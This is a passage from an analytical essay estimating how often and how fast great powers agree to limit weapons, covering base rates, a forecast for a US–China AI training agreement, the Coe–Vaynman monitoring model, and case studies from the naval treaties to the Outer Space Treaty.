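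All these figures are very uncertain. The Agresti–Coull interval, which the blog Entropic Thoughts explains, is a simple way to estimate the range. It adds two successes and two failures to the data, then extends two standard errors either side of the new proportion. Six windows in nine become eight in thirteen, and the interval runs from 35% to 89%. Near zero, this approximation produces negative probabilities, so for eight empty windows it is better to use Laplace's starting assumption. The headline estimate for those windows is 10%, and the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.3% to 34%.

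Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume the windows are independent draws from one fixed rate. A future rivalry may have a different rate from the last one.

### One technology at a time

Most forecasts about arms control concern a particular weapon, so they need a rate per technology.

The table below covers 19 technologies that great powers first used or tested in the twentieth or twenty-first century. A limit here means the first binding agreement signed by the main rivals of the time that restricts building, testing or keeping the weapon. The dates for talks cover the negotiations that led to that agreement, including rounds that broke down. For weapons without a limit, the last column gives the wait up to 2026.

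| Technology | First use or test | Talks opened | Limit signed | In force | Years from first use to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleships | 1906 | 1921 | 1922 | 1923 | 16 |
| Bomber aircraft | 1911 | 1969 | 1979 | Never | 68 |
| Submarines in war | 1914 | 1921 | 1930 | 1930 | 16 |
| Poison gas | 1915 | 1976 | 1990 | Never | 75 |
| Tanks | 1916 | 1989 | 1990 | 1992 | 74 |
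| Aircraft carriers | 1918 | 1921 | 1922 | 1923 | 4 |
| Biological weapons | 1940 | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 32 |
| Guided bombs | 1943 | None | None | – | 83 so far |
| Nuclear explosives | 1945 | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 18 |
| Nuclear artillery | 1953 | None | None | – | 73 so far |
| Intermediate-range nuclear missiles | 1956 | 1980 | 1987 | 1988 | 31 |
| Long-range missiles | 1957 | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 15 |
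| Anti-satellite weapons | 1959 | 1978 | None | – | 67 so far |
| Spy satellites | 1960 | None | None | – | 66 so far |
| Missile defences | 1961 | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 11 |
| Neutron bombs | 1963 | None | None | – | 63 so far |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 1968 | 1969 | 1979 | Never | 11 |
| Armed drones | 2001 | None | None | – | 25 so far |
| Cyberweapons that damage machinery | 2010 | 2004 | None | – | 16 so far |

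Rivals eventually signed a limit on 12 of the 19, or 63%, but that figure depends heavily on how each case is coded. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, ten years after the first large attack, but rivals did not sign a binding limit on making and keeping it until the US–Soviet agreement of 1990. That agreement never took effect, so the limit came into force only with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. SALT II also never took effect, so there were no legal caps on bombers or on missile warheads until START I took effect in 1994.

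A sceptic could remove tanks from the successes because the CFE Treaty capped them only in Europe, submarines because the naval limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and nuclear explosives because the 1963 treaty restricted tests without limiting bombs. That leaves nine in 19, or 47%. A more generous coder could follow CNAS, which treats anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs as successful cases of tacit restraint between the superpowers. Adding those two to the original count gives 14 in 19, or 74%.

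The list of technologies can be disputed in the same way. Nobody seriously proposed to limit radar or the jet engine, and adding ten more inventions like those would lower the rate to 41%, with no natural point to stop adding them. The table also leaves out the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, which kept weapons out of places where neither side had yet put any. A forecaster interested in a weapon that nobody has deployed would need to include those cases.

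The 19 technologies went a combined 764 years without a limit, counting each one's years separately and stopping when a limit was signed. Twelve limits in 764 technology-years is a rate of 1.6% a year, or about 8% over five years. The 8% is the chance for a single technology, compared with an 85% chance of a limit on anything at all.

The 8% is probably a little low for a period of intense rivalry, since the 764 years include the 1990s, when there was arguably no great-power rivalry to produce such a limit. But it may be too high for a new weapon, because only aircraft carriers came under a limit within five years of first use, and they were a small addition to a treaty about battleships. Of the 18 technologies that are at least 20 years old, seven had a limit by their twentieth year.

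### Why lists of treaties make the wait look short

Among the 12 technologies that rivals have limited, the median time from first use to the signing of a treaty was 17 years. This figure understates the typical wait because it excludes the seven technologies that rivals have never limited, including guided bombs, which were first used 83 years ago.

The current ages of technologies that still have no limit can't be used as their full waits either, because those waits aren't over. Survival analysis handles this by counting each technology only for the years it is known to have gone without a limit. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, estimates that about half of the technologies still had no limit 32 years after they appeared. The typical wait is therefore at least 32 years, nearly double the figure from treaties alone. It could be much longer, because no technology in the table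 got its first limit between its 33rd and 67th year.

Most of that time passed before talks began. Among the 12 technologies with a limit, the median time from first use to the start of talks was 14 years, while the median from the start of talks to signature was only four. The treaties that took effect did so within three years of signature. Some talks took much longer than the median, such as the SALT negotiations, which ran from 1969 to 1979 (Bodovitz 2026, *How the Cold War Superpowers Tried to Reduce the Threat*).

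START I took almost as long, from 1982 to 1991. Both sides said they wanted strategic stability, but they disagreed about what it required. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), Washington's view prevailed in the final treaty rather than being reconciled with Moscow's. On that reading, part of the delay was the time before Moscow was willing to accept Washington's terms, so a forecaster can't treat the whole delay as time needed to draft a complicated text.

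### Guest's estimate from five reference classes

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used past negotiations to forecast how long an AI agreement would take. The agreement Guest had in mind would include both the United States and China and would regulate large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Guest averaged five reference classes:

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) |
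|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered this to about four, with a 90% interval of two to eight years, mainly because frightened leaders would negotiate faster than usual. The adjustment was small because leaders might also stall while they learned which safety measures worked. Guest also counted from an earlier point than the historical data did, the moment when alarm about AI became widespread, but expected this to add only a few months. Guest gave a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be fully in force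 or states would at least be following most of it informally.

The safeguards agreements contribute 1.9 of the 4.5 years, and without them the average falls to 3.3. Unlike the other classes, they are deals between individual states and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their waiting time runs from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its inspection agreement took effect. A country with no nuclear weapons and little urgency to complete its agreement is a doubtful guide to how two rivals would negotiate over a technology that both are racing to build. However, these agreements do involve detailed inspection, which the typical multilateral treaty does not.

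Guest acknowledged that the five classes overlap, so the spread in the data understates the uncertainty. The interval of two to eight years was partly an attempt to correct for this by judgement.

The more important limitation is that the four-year figure assumes an agreement is reached. Guest first assumed widespread alarm among policymakers and the public in both countries, and a hard push for the agreement by people worried about AI risk. Even then, Guest gave only a 40% chance that the two governments would eventually negotiate seriously enough to reach a deal, if a catastrophe did not come first. Guest got that number by multiplying two guesses: a 60% chance that the United States and some of its allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China, and a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. Neither guess was based on a base rate, because Guest found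 no useful data on how often proposed agreements succeed.

Four years is a good estimate of how long serious talks last. It matches the median time from the opening of talks to signature in the table of technologies, although the two figures are not independent because they share some of the same treaties. It is not an estimate of the total wait for an AI agreement, because it excludes the 14 years that typically passed before talks on a weapon began, as well as the weapons for which talks never began.

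### Rates per proposal and the problem of selection

Kreps's dataset of proposed agreements is the obvious source for a success rate per proposal, but its published description gives no totals.

At most roughly 76% of the superpowers' arms control negotiations succeeded. Their 17 agreements came out of 16 negotiations, because the ABM Treaty and SALT I shared one. At least five other negotiations ended without a treaty: the 1964 talks on freezing missile and bomber numbers, and later talks on a comprehensive test ban, anti-satellite weapons, naval forces in the Indian Ocean and troops in central Europe. That makes 16 successes in 21 negotiations, and any other failures would lower the rate.

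That 76% does not apply to new proposals, because governments mostly open formal talks when they think the talks might succeed. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and found that most treaties had been in preparation for years or decades before formal talks began. Officials work out definitions and methods of verification, then wait for a political opening. Many hopeless ideas have dropped out by the time talks start.

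The success rate depends on whether it includes technologies that never reached formal talks. Great powers held formal talks on 14 of the 19 technologies in the table and signed a limit on 12 of those 14. That is 86% of the technologies with talks, but 63% of the full list.

Studies of arms control often add a second round of selection when they choose cases. Bennett examined ten treaties, chosen partly for their high numbers of ratifications and good compliance, which helps explain how successful treaties come about but can't show how often attempts succeed. Coe and Vaynman compare two failed Cold War negotiations with two successful ones, so the 50% success rate in their sample comes from the study's design. CNAS set out to include failures, but of the 37 entries in its summary since 1868, only one is a proposed treaty that never took effect (an attempt to ban submarines), three are cases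 of tacit restraint, and the other 33 all involve a written agreement. The real share of proposals that succeeded can't be close to 33 in 37.

Selection can also make the success rate look too low, because some proposals are not serious attempts to reach agreement. In the first round of the INF negotiations, for example, the United States called for inspections at any time and in any place. Coe and Vaynman report that American policymakers eventually concluded that they couldn't accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have learned too much. A proposal that its own sponsor would refuse is hardly a fair test of whether rivals can agree. The rate per proposal therefore probably understates the chance that a serious offer will lead to agreement. An idea that rivals have not yet begun to negotiate is less likely to succeed than the rate per negotiation suggests.

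If formal talks on a technology have not begun, a forecast needs both the chance that talks open and the chance that they succeed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that talks open in the next five years, and three-quarters of such talks eventually produce a treaty limiting the technology. The chance that talks open in that period and eventually lead to a treaty is then 15%. The chance that a treaty is signed within the five years is lower, because the typical negotiation takes about four years.

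## Whether each side can check the other

Rivals are more likely to open talks, and to finish them, if each side can tell whether the other is cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove it is keeping its promise by letting the other side inspect it. But an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal too much. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

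### The temptation to cheat

In the model, two states bargain repeatedly over something both want, such as influence in a region. In the basic version, only one of them can arm, and the other monitors it. In each period, the monitoring state proposes how to divide the prize. If the arming state accepts, it then decides whether to pay for a secret attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, both states know at once, and the newly armed state can demand a larger share from then on. The monitoring state can respond to the threat by building its own weapons, imposing sanctions or attacking. The model treats all three as costly conflict.

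Without an agreement, the arming state keeps trying to arm, and its rival either tolerates this or fights. Under an agreement, the arming state holds back in return for a better share than it could otherwise get. If the rival detects an attempt to arm, it withdraws the better share, and both states return to arming or conflict.

A closed deal, which relies on unilateral monitoring alone, is possible if

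δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the value today of one unit of benefit next period.
- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the total that the two states save by having a deal instead of an arms race or a war.
- k is the cost of one period's attempt to arm.
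- G is what the arming state gains if it arms successfully, compared with what it gets if its rival catches and punishes it.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. The left side is the expected penalty. S is the largest reward the monitoring state could offer without ending up worse off than with no deal. A state that cheats loses that reward if it succeeds in arming, because its rival then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and its rival notices the attempt.

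Suppose δ = 0.95, k = 0.1, S = 2, G = 5 and λ = 0.1. The temptation to cheat is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.375. The penalty is 0.19 + 1.71τ, where τ is the chance of detection. For the penalty to at least match the temptation, τ must be at least 0.185/1.71, or about 11%. If λ doubles to 0.2 with everything else unchanged, the minimum rises to about 31%. The table also covers faster arming and a smaller prize for cheating.

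| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Detection needed if G = 5 | Detection needed if G = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | None |
| 20% | 31% | 6% |
| 30% | 57% | 14% |
| 40% | 91% | 25% |
| 50% | No deal possible | 39% |

A deal can hold without near-certain detection. At the 11% level, a state that cheated in every period would succeed about half the time before its rival noticed. The deal still holds because cheating would mean trading a reliable reward for an expensive gamble.

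How much a country could gain by cheating matters as much as how fast it could arm. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a country skilled in nuclear technology. A treaty that allows it a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than one that allows it none, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power much less if it already had a hundred. Dual-use technology makes cheating harder to detect, since a rival has to distinguish a weapon from its civilian equivalent. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyberweapons of similar military importance.

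In the bottom row of the table, no amount of monitoring is enough if G = 5, because a cheating state too often succeeds before its rival can respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that each period is too short for much arming to succeed. This is a strong assumption for a technology that can advance quickly, since detection helps a state only if it still has time to act.

In most rivalries both states can arm, and Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in their online appendix. The savings from the deal then have to give both states enough reason not to cheat. If two identical states had the values in the first example, each would need a 33% chance of detecting the other's cheating, up from 11%. The increase would be smaller if the deal also saved more, as it might when two states stop arming instead of one.

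### When inspection gives away too much

If unilateral monitoring is too weak, the arming state can admit inspectors or hand over data, which makes the agreement an open deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to arm. Under perfect inspection, a state that cheated would be no better off than if it had armed without an agreement, and both sides would lose the savings. The two governments would not need to trust each other or have peaceful intentions.

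In practice, inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

The earlier numbers illustrate the upper limit. With δ = 0.95, a prize worth 1 in each period is worth 20 in total. Suppose that λ is still 0.2 and G is still 5, and that conflict would leave the monitoring state with 16 and the arming state with 2, so a deal saves 2. If the inspectors' information would raise the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict from 16 to more than about 17.1, no open deal is possible, because the prize is too small to keep the monitoring state from attacking while also keeping the arming state from expelling the inspectors and arming.

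The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Inspections have to be more intrusive if a weapon is small, quick to build, or similar to civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear material with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. The first needs less intrusive inspections because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, while a small team could assemble a bomb at one of many military bases and pass off its explosive tests as conventional ones.

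The trade-off also depends on what other secrets a state keeps in the same places. Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme case. It had no banned weapons by the time the United States invaded in 2003, yet it had obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. The office that hid its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Anyone who inspected that office closely enough to clear Iraq would also have learned how to reach its leader.

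American and Soviet officials recognised the problem early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for Moscow to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets, and it tried to work out which side would learn more. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the United Nations that states might use what inspectors saw against the country they had inspected.

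The theory predicts a closed deal where unilateral monitoring is good enough, an open deal where inspection is both necessary and safe enough, and no deal otherwise. Coe and Vaynman test it on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which they chose to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean that the trade-off explains 40% of failures to control arms.

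Coe and Vaynman also did not search systematically for weapons that were easy to monitor but that rivals left unlimited. Such cases would count against the theory. One example is the aircraft carrier, which the superpowers never limited during the Cold War, although carriers were at least as easy to count as the battleships limited in 1922. Easy monitoring may be necessary for most limits, but it does not seem to be enough.

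### Battleships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. In the London treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan also capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Neither treaty provided for inspectors. The great powers discussed limits on aircraft and armies over the same period but agreed on none.

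The archival records that Coe and Vaynman cite fit their explanation for the naval treaties well. In 1921 the British Admiralty expected to hear "from one source or another" if a country began building a battleship or a submarine. France stated at the Washington conference that a state could hardly lay down a large ship without the world knowing. These views matter more than a 1932 Admiralty paper because they date from when governments were deciding whether to sign. In that paper, the Admiralty acknowledged that spies could not detect a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but thought a large one would soon become obvious. Since battleships took years to build, a rival would have time to respond.

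Aircraft were much harder to monitor. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and British officials wrote in 1921 of the "narrow line" between commercial and military aviation. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could tell where the civilian industry ended. Armies posed a similar problem, since a country with conscription could call up trained men quickly. Coe and Vaynman suggest that governments could have avoided the difficulty by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. A rival could easily have spotted violations, but the economic cost would have been enormous.

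Inspection could have solved the problem in principle. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France thought the system had worked. France insisted on similar inspections for any new limit on land or air forces. Britain refused, largely because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" in 1933. The United States worried that inspections would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

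The American worry fits the model well, because Japan could have used the information in a war. The British worry fits less well, because officials feared that inspection would show France, a friendly country, that Britain could not honour its promise to defend it against Germany. That would still have damaged British security, but not by helping an enemy plan an attack.

One rival explanation is that governments limited offensive weapons and left defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in conference transcripts and internal British and American papers. Negotiators discussed the distinction but never agreed on a definition, and each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

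The dispute over Germany is a more serious alternative explanation for the lack of a treaty on armies. France wanted to keep Germany militarily inferior, while Germany wanted equality, and no inspection system could have settled that disagreement. The archives are therefore better evidence that monitoring made the naval treaties possible than that a lack of monitoring prevented a treaty on armies.

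### From the 1964 freeze to SALT I

On 21 January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics of American and Soviet strategic weapons. It would have covered long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. His government had not yet decided how to verify it. In June, according to the State Department's *Summary of Actions* (1964), senior officials still had to settle what controls to apply to launchers and whether spot inspections would need aerial surveillance. They also discussed the risk of exposing intelligence sources.

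The Soviet delegation saw the American inspection plan in August and rejected it as excessive, even though it did not require a count of existing stocks. According to a declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted in private that something might be possible if Washington dropped its inspection demands, but he made no counterproposal. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had already summed up traditional Soviet policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament" in March, when an American official raised the inspection of closed plants, according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

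American officials had doubts about inspection too. In papers from 1964 that Coe and Vaynman cite, they worried that checking re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead through the atmosphere, would reveal American warhead designs. They decided against inspecting the sites that made these vehicles, but also concluded that they couldn't verify Soviet compliance without doing so. This is the most severe form of the trade-off, because neither government was willing to accept the inspections that the freeze seemed to require.

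The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze launcher numbers for five years. The ABM Treaty, signed with it, allowed each country two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. The United States accepted both without inspections, which was a major change. According to the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, the United States had insisted on some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks with Moscow from 1946 to 1970.

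Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, but their appendix overstates the contrast. It dates the launch of spy satellites to after the failed freeze, although the first reached orbit in 1960. It also misdates SALT I to 1979. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes American intelligence on Soviet strategic weapons as already "excellent" in 1964. In 1963, Khrushchev had remarked that each side could now photograph the other from space.

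By 1972, satellites could reliably count more than before, and American officials were more willing to depend on them. In 1964 the agency was more willing to rely on unilateral monitoring than the CIA or the Defense Department was. By January 1967 it had helped the State Department draft a proposal for a freeze that would depend on such monitoring.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1967) objected to that draft, pointing out that American intelligence agencies could not agree on whether the Tallinn system, a new Soviet network of radars and interceptors, could shoot down missiles. Their objection shows that there was no clear moment when satellites became good enough to check compliance, because officials looking at the same intelligence set different standards.

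Disputes like this one have led many scholars to blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how much cheating might go undetected. If inspection posed no security risk, both governments could have accepted enough of it to satisfy the most suspicious hawk.

SALT I's limits are the best evidence for their theory. The freeze proposed in 1964 would have covered the numbers and characteristics of missiles. The 1967 draft proposed no limit on changes to missile characteristics, because American intelligence could not detect such changes. SALT I limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count, rather than the missiles inside them. Negotiators seem to have based the limits on what each side could see.

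The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union had caught up. In 1964 a freeze would have locked in a large American lead, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Moscow was unwilling to accept measures that preserved it. Many American officers valued the lead. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs opposed a plan to cut delivery vehicles because it would give up nuclear superiority for almost nothing, according to a memorandum later published by the State Department. James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) argues that such beliefs shaped how willing the United States was to negotiate. By 1972 Washington was prepared to sign an agreement that let the Soviet Union have more launchers than the United States.

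Nixon also had competitive reasons to sign. The Soviet Union was adding launchers quickly and the United States was not, so a freeze mainly restrained the Soviets. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the deal's supporters compared the agreed ceilings with the forces they expected in five years without an agreement, and concluded that the deal would halt Soviet momentum. This matches Maurer's finding that American officials favoured limits on the weapons in which Moscow had an advantage.

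Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through a treaty that preserves its lead. That answer is not convincing for 1964, because the freeze would have preserved the American lead and Moscow refused it. In their model, the stronger state can win over the weaker one with concessions on other issues, but the freeze offered no obvious concession.

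The fact that talks failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972 can't separate the two explanations, because satellites improved and the Soviet Union caught up over the same years. The details of the negotiations help more:

- **Launchers, not missiles:** Monitoring explains why SALT I limited launchers and left the missiles alone. Parity gives no reason for that choice.
- **No Soviet counterproposal in 1964:** If inspections had been the only obstacle, Moscow could have offered a freeze without them. Parity explains its silence better.
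- **Obsolete bombers:** In 1964 Moscow also rejected an American offer for both sides to destroy ageing medium bombers. It complained that this wasn't serious disarmament, which had little to do with monitoring.
- **Missiles with several warheads:** Both explanations apply. In 1967 the Joint Chiefs opposed even discussing these missiles with Moscow, because they wanted to protect an American lead. They also doubted that a ban on full-scale flight tests would stop a country from deploying them.

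The two explanations also overlap. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons, partly because verification might reveal the size of its stockpile, which was much smaller than the American one. A weaker country can have more to lose from inspection, so the trade-off may have eased as the Soviet Union caught up. The superpowers probably needed both parity, which made Moscow willing to accept a freeze, and better satellites, which determined what weapons the freeze could cover.

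### The INF negotiations

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring the intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty banned. These missiles were smaller than the ones covered by SALT I, and their launchers could move at night. Each side needed inspections to confirm that the other had destroyed its missiles and stopped making them.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, Soviet officials believed the United States was demanding unlimited inspections to discover the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. American officials had second thoughts too, because Soviet inspectors would gain access to American stealth technology, radar and factories. They nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops", because Soviet inspectors could in theory have demanded to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether, according to Coe and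 Vaynman.

The hardest technical problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage and looked alike from outside. Opening every missile container would have caught a banned SS-20 but also revealed the SS-25's design. In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, for ways to monitor a factory's exits. Sandia built a full-scale test site, and engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could measure a missile's second stage without opening the container. The United States then proposed to monitor just one production site in each country. American officials accepted that Moscow could still hide some violations, but they thought it could not hide enough to matter.

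The Soviet position changed during the second round, from 1985 to 1987. In August 1986 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, debated inspections of conventional forces in Europe. The head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. By then they suspected that secrecy protected the military from embarrassment more than it protected the country from attack. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that resistance to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

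Gorbachev's politics may therefore have mattered more than the scanner. The best evidence is the order of the two sides' offers. In April 1987 Gorbachev proposed very intrusive inspections to the American secretary of state. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, offered to let inspectors inside missile factories when the United States was asking only to station them at the gates. If the Soviets had agreed only because the scanner protected their secrets, they would have had little reason to offer more access than the scanner needed. Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were bluffs, but internal Soviet papers show that officials were seriously considering inspections.

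The redesign reveals more about the American side. In November 1987, less than a month before the signing, the remaining disputes were mostly about verification, and the United States was trying to keep some of its own sites off the inspection list. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, later described the problem as a trade-off between being certain about Soviet behaviour and protecting American secrets. Limited inspections gave the United States a treaty it could accept at home as well as impose on the Soviet Union.

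Coe and Vaynman interpret the Soviet change as a new judgement that the trade-off was mild. That description is fair, but it doesn't explain why the judgement changed. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that earlier Soviet leaders had also feared that openness would weaken the system's authority at home. If so, the severity of the trade-off depended on who was in power as well as on the missiles. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* likewise links arms control to domestic political volatility, such as the arrival of a new leader. A forecaster therefore can't judge from the technology alone whether inspection is acceptable.

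American bargaining power had also increased between the two rounds. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had SS-20 missiles that could hit every European capital, and the United States and its allies had no equivalent in place, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*. The United States was asking the Soviet Union to trade missiles it already had for American ones that had not yet arrived. The first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. When talks resumed in 1985, both sides had missiles to trade. Verification was clearly the last major obstacle in 1987, but that doesn't show it was the main one in 1983.

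## Antarctica, outer space and other limits set before deployment

In 1959, 28 years before it signed the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to open its stations in Antarctica, where it had no weapons to hide, to inspectors at any time. The treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed all kept weapons out of places where neither superpower had yet put any, and they were three of the first five limits that both superpowers signed. Rivals seem to agree easily to limit what neither badly wants. The record supports this better than the broader claim, suggested by these three treaties, that rivals agree most easily to limit what neither yet has.

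### The Antarctic Treaty

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but each reserved the right to make one later.

The United States at first wanted to exclude the Soviet Union from talks on Antarctica's future. In 1954 President Eisenhower expressed "hearty agreement" with this policy, according to Klotz in *America on the Ice*. The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, made the policy unworkable. Twelve countries did research in Antarctica under a "gentlemen's agreement" that scientists could work anywhere, whoever claimed the land. The Soviet Union built six stations and announced that it would stay.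 After it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, a few commentators suggested that it might use Antarctica as a base for missiles or submarines.

In May 1958 the United States invited the other 11 countries to negotiate a treaty. The roughly 60 preparatory sessions went slowly, partly because the Soviet delegates would discuss only procedure. The formal conference then took seven weeks, as Time's *Disarming the Penguins* reported, and all 12 countries signed the treaty on 1 December 1959.

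The American delegation had instructions to sign only if the United States gained an effective right to inspect all activities in Antarctica, and only if the Soviet Union and the seven claimants signed too, according to the State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*. Australia and Argentina had proposed a compromise that allowed non-military nuclear explosions after notice and consultation. The Soviet delegation preferred a complete ban, according to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, and argued that exceptions would complicate inspection. The final treaty bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

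The Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapon tests, though soldiers may support scientific work. Article IV freezes territorial claims. Countries keep the claims they have, but nothing they do while the treaty is in force can strengthen them. The claimants wanted the military ban partly because of this freeze, according to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They feared that others might threaten them from land they claimed but could not control.

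Under the Antarctic Treaty, inspectors may enter any station and examine ships and aircraft where they load or unload, and any party may observe the continent from the air. There was little conflict there between transparency and security. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the system would provide practical experience of international inspection, and the United States hoped it would ease later treaties on nuclear testing and disarmament. Others in Washington had liked the treaty because they expected it to have no influence on wider disarmament talks, a view that Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, attributes to the Eisenhower administration. On inspection, that expectation proved more accurate, since Moscow continued for a long time to refuse inspectors on Soviet territory.

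### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit began as a joint promise in 1963. The Kennedy administration wanted to avoid the political trouble that Soviet bombs in orbit would cause, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. Inspection was again an obstacle. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow was "very wary" of it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on inspection. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a declaration, and in October the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit.

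The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 made the resolution's limit legally binding. The treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on the moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. It also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapon tests on celestial bodies, in wording that Musto describes as almost identical to the Antarctic Treaty's.

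The treaty allows most military uses of space. States may still fire nuclear warheads through space on long-range ballistic missiles, because these missiles don't enter orbit. They may also operate spy satellites and other military satellites. Conventional weapons in orbit are generally legal too, according to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear*. So are conventional weapons that attack satellites from the ground, which the superpowers tried and failed to limit in 1978–79.

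Inspection is also much weaker than in Antarctica. The United States wanted free access to any station on the moon, but the Soviet Union insisted on visits by prior arrangement, open only to states that offered the same in return. Neither side proposed opening its satellites to inspection. American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, presumably because inspectors would have learned about American spy satellites. Both governments were therefore protecting their use of satellites while giving up a use of space that they did not value.

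Nuclear bombs in orbit looked like poor weapons in the 1960s. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, but the Earth turns beneath it, so it might pass close to a particular city only twice a day. A state would need about 24 armed satellites to have a bomb within reach of that city every half hour. A single missile in a silo could be launched at any time and hit the city roughly half an hour later, and it would be easier to maintain and control.

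This also explains why the United States accepted a ban that it could not fully verify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1966 that the country had no way to confirm whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction. According to a government memo of February 1967, a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. But officials reasoned that a single bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, and that the Soviet Union could not hide the large programme it would need to gain an advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating was small, so weak monitoring was enough.

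### The Soviet fractional orbital system

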